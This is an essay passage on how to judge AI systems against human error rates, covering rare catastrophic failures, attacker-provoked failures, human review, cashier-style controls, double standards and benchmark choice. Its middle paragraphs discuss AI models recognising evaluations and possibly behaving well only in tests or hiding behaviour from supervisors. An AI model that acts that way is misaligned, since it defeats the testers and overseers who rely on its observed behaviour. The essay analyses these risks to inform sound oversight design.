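Catastrophes may be too rare for error comparisons to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of US drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had travelled about that far by June 2026, and a major software update could make the earlier miles poor evidence of the updated cars' safety. Even a tiny failure rate can matter if each failure does enough harm. If a catastrophic failure did 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, one such failure per million cases would add as much expected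 harm as a rise of 10 percentage points in the ordinary error rate. Ruling out a rate that high would take about three million test cases without such a failure.

Other failures happen because somebody provokes them. A system that fails on one random case in 10,000 looks safe, but an attacker who finds such a case can submit it a thousand times, so how often it comes up in use depends on the attacker. Attackers can trick people too, but a trick that fools an AI will probably work on every copy of it, while one bank clerk may spot a trick that fooled another.

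A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only then. Repeating the official test would never have revealed this, but researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. To behave well only in tests, an AI would have to recognise them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though less well than people could. A model that can recognise tests won't necessarily exploit that ability, but the ability weakens the assumption that test results carry over to real use.

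Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list everything an AI agent might do, because developers build agents to choose their own steps in a task. They conclude that people need to supervise agents while they work.

The limits of testing alone don't support that conclusion, because they apply to the supervisor too. If a failure is too rare to test for, nobody knows how often a supervisor would catch it either, and a supervisor who has seen only good work for months is poorly prepared to notice it. An AI that hid its behaviour from testers might also hide it from a supervisor.

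Organisations face a similar problem with trusted employees. A bank can't test a new cashier for a theft that might happen in ten years, so it limits how much money one cashier can move, requires a second signature for large payments and keeps records that the cashier can't alter. It could restrict an AI system in the same way by requiring a person's approval for the few actions that would be disastrous and hard to undo. The bank would choose those actions by the size of the possible harm, whatever the AI's error rate. Error comparisons would still help it decide how much oversight the AI's ordinary work needs, and failing ordinary tests would be reason enough to reject an AI.

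### Is a stricter standard for AI a double standard?

People seem to hold AI to a stricter standard than humans, as the Danish radiology staff did when asked about acceptable error rates. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) objected that critics similarly demand more explanation from algorithms than human decision-makers can offer, since people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable.

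Part of the difference is in the evidence needed to show that a standard is met, not in the standard itself. A British learner can get a full driving licence after about 40 minutes on the road with an examiner, because examiners already know a lot about people in general. Someone who handles a roundabout well will almost certainly also recognise a child stepping off a bus. With an AI, success on one task is weaker evidence of success on the next, so a regulator needs far more test miles to establish the same level of safety and isn't applying a double standard by asking for them.

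Faults shared across copies of an AI system are another reason to treat AI differently from humans, but they justify separate monitoring more than a lower permitted error rate. The same would be true of faults in a human procedure that every hospital copied.

If a human and an AI reader have the same error rate, the same kinds of error and the same risk of a shared fault, a patient has no obvious reason to prefer the human's mistakes. The comparison should also work in both directions. On type A scans, only the person is right in 5 cases and only the AI is right in 75. If the 5 cases justify having people check the AI, the 75 are a stronger reason to have the AI check people. A hospital that wants only the first kind of check is applying a double standard, unless it has another reason for wanting a person to decide.

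### Average, competent or best human performance

Suppose five radiologists have error rates of 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%, and an AI has an error rate of 11%. The AI's error rate is lower than the radiologists' average of 12% but higher than those of the best two. Whether the AI is good enough depends on what the hospital is deciding.

The AI should be compared with whatever it would replace. If patients would otherwise see whichever radiologist is on duty, the right benchmark for total errors is the radiologists' average error rate. But if the AI would mostly take over work from the radiologist with the 8% error rate, it would add errors despite beating the average. In a clinic with no radiologist, the alternative may be a scan that nobody reads for a week.

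The competent standard is better suited to complaints about a particular case. A patient whose bleed went unnoticed can fairly ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and the hospital's average performance doesn't answer that question. The standard also prevents poor human performance from excusing poor machine performance. A driverless car shouldn't be allowed to speed past a school, even if most drivers do. The standard's weakness is that somebody has to decide what competence means, and experts who know how the case turned out may set the level by what they believe they would have done.

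Comparing the AI with the best person makes sense only if that person could do the work. One excellent radiologist can't read every scan in a country, so rejecting an AI for being slightly worse than that radiologist would leave most patients with readers who are worse than both. The best human result is more useful as a target, because it proves that the scan contains the information needed for a right answer, so the developer can still improve the AI.

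### What more data could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. A hospital could randomly assign scans to be reviewed or not and compare what happens to the patients. That would show whether its reviewers reduce harm, which would settle the question at that hospital for people who judge oversight by its results. Green's claim that promised oversight helps bad systems get adopted is harder to test, but researchers could compare agencies that must prove their oversight works with agencies that need only promise it. Crash reconstructions can estimate how often an attentive driver would have avoided a driverless car's crash.

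Whether 70 fewer errors among most patients justify 50 more among those who have had brain surgery is a value judgment that data can't settle. So is how many extra wrongful refusals to accept in order to give people a human hearing. Surveys of what people would choose are relevant, but even if most people don't mind whether a human decides their case, the minority who do may still have a right to a human decision. An organisation that presents these value judgments as technical findings makes them harder to challenge.

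Rare and hidden failures fall between the two. They are matters of fact, but the evidence may not exist when the organisation has to decide. It must then either go ahead with the system until someone proves it dangerous, which puts the risk on the public, or wait until someone proves it safe, which puts the risk on those who would have benefited.

The reason for having a person oversee an AI also affects what that person's job should be. If the job is to catch errors, the reviewer needs enough time for each case, and their catch rate needs to be measured. A reviewer who is there because people are owed a hearing needs time to listen and the authority to make exceptions, and would still be needed if the AI never made a mistake.
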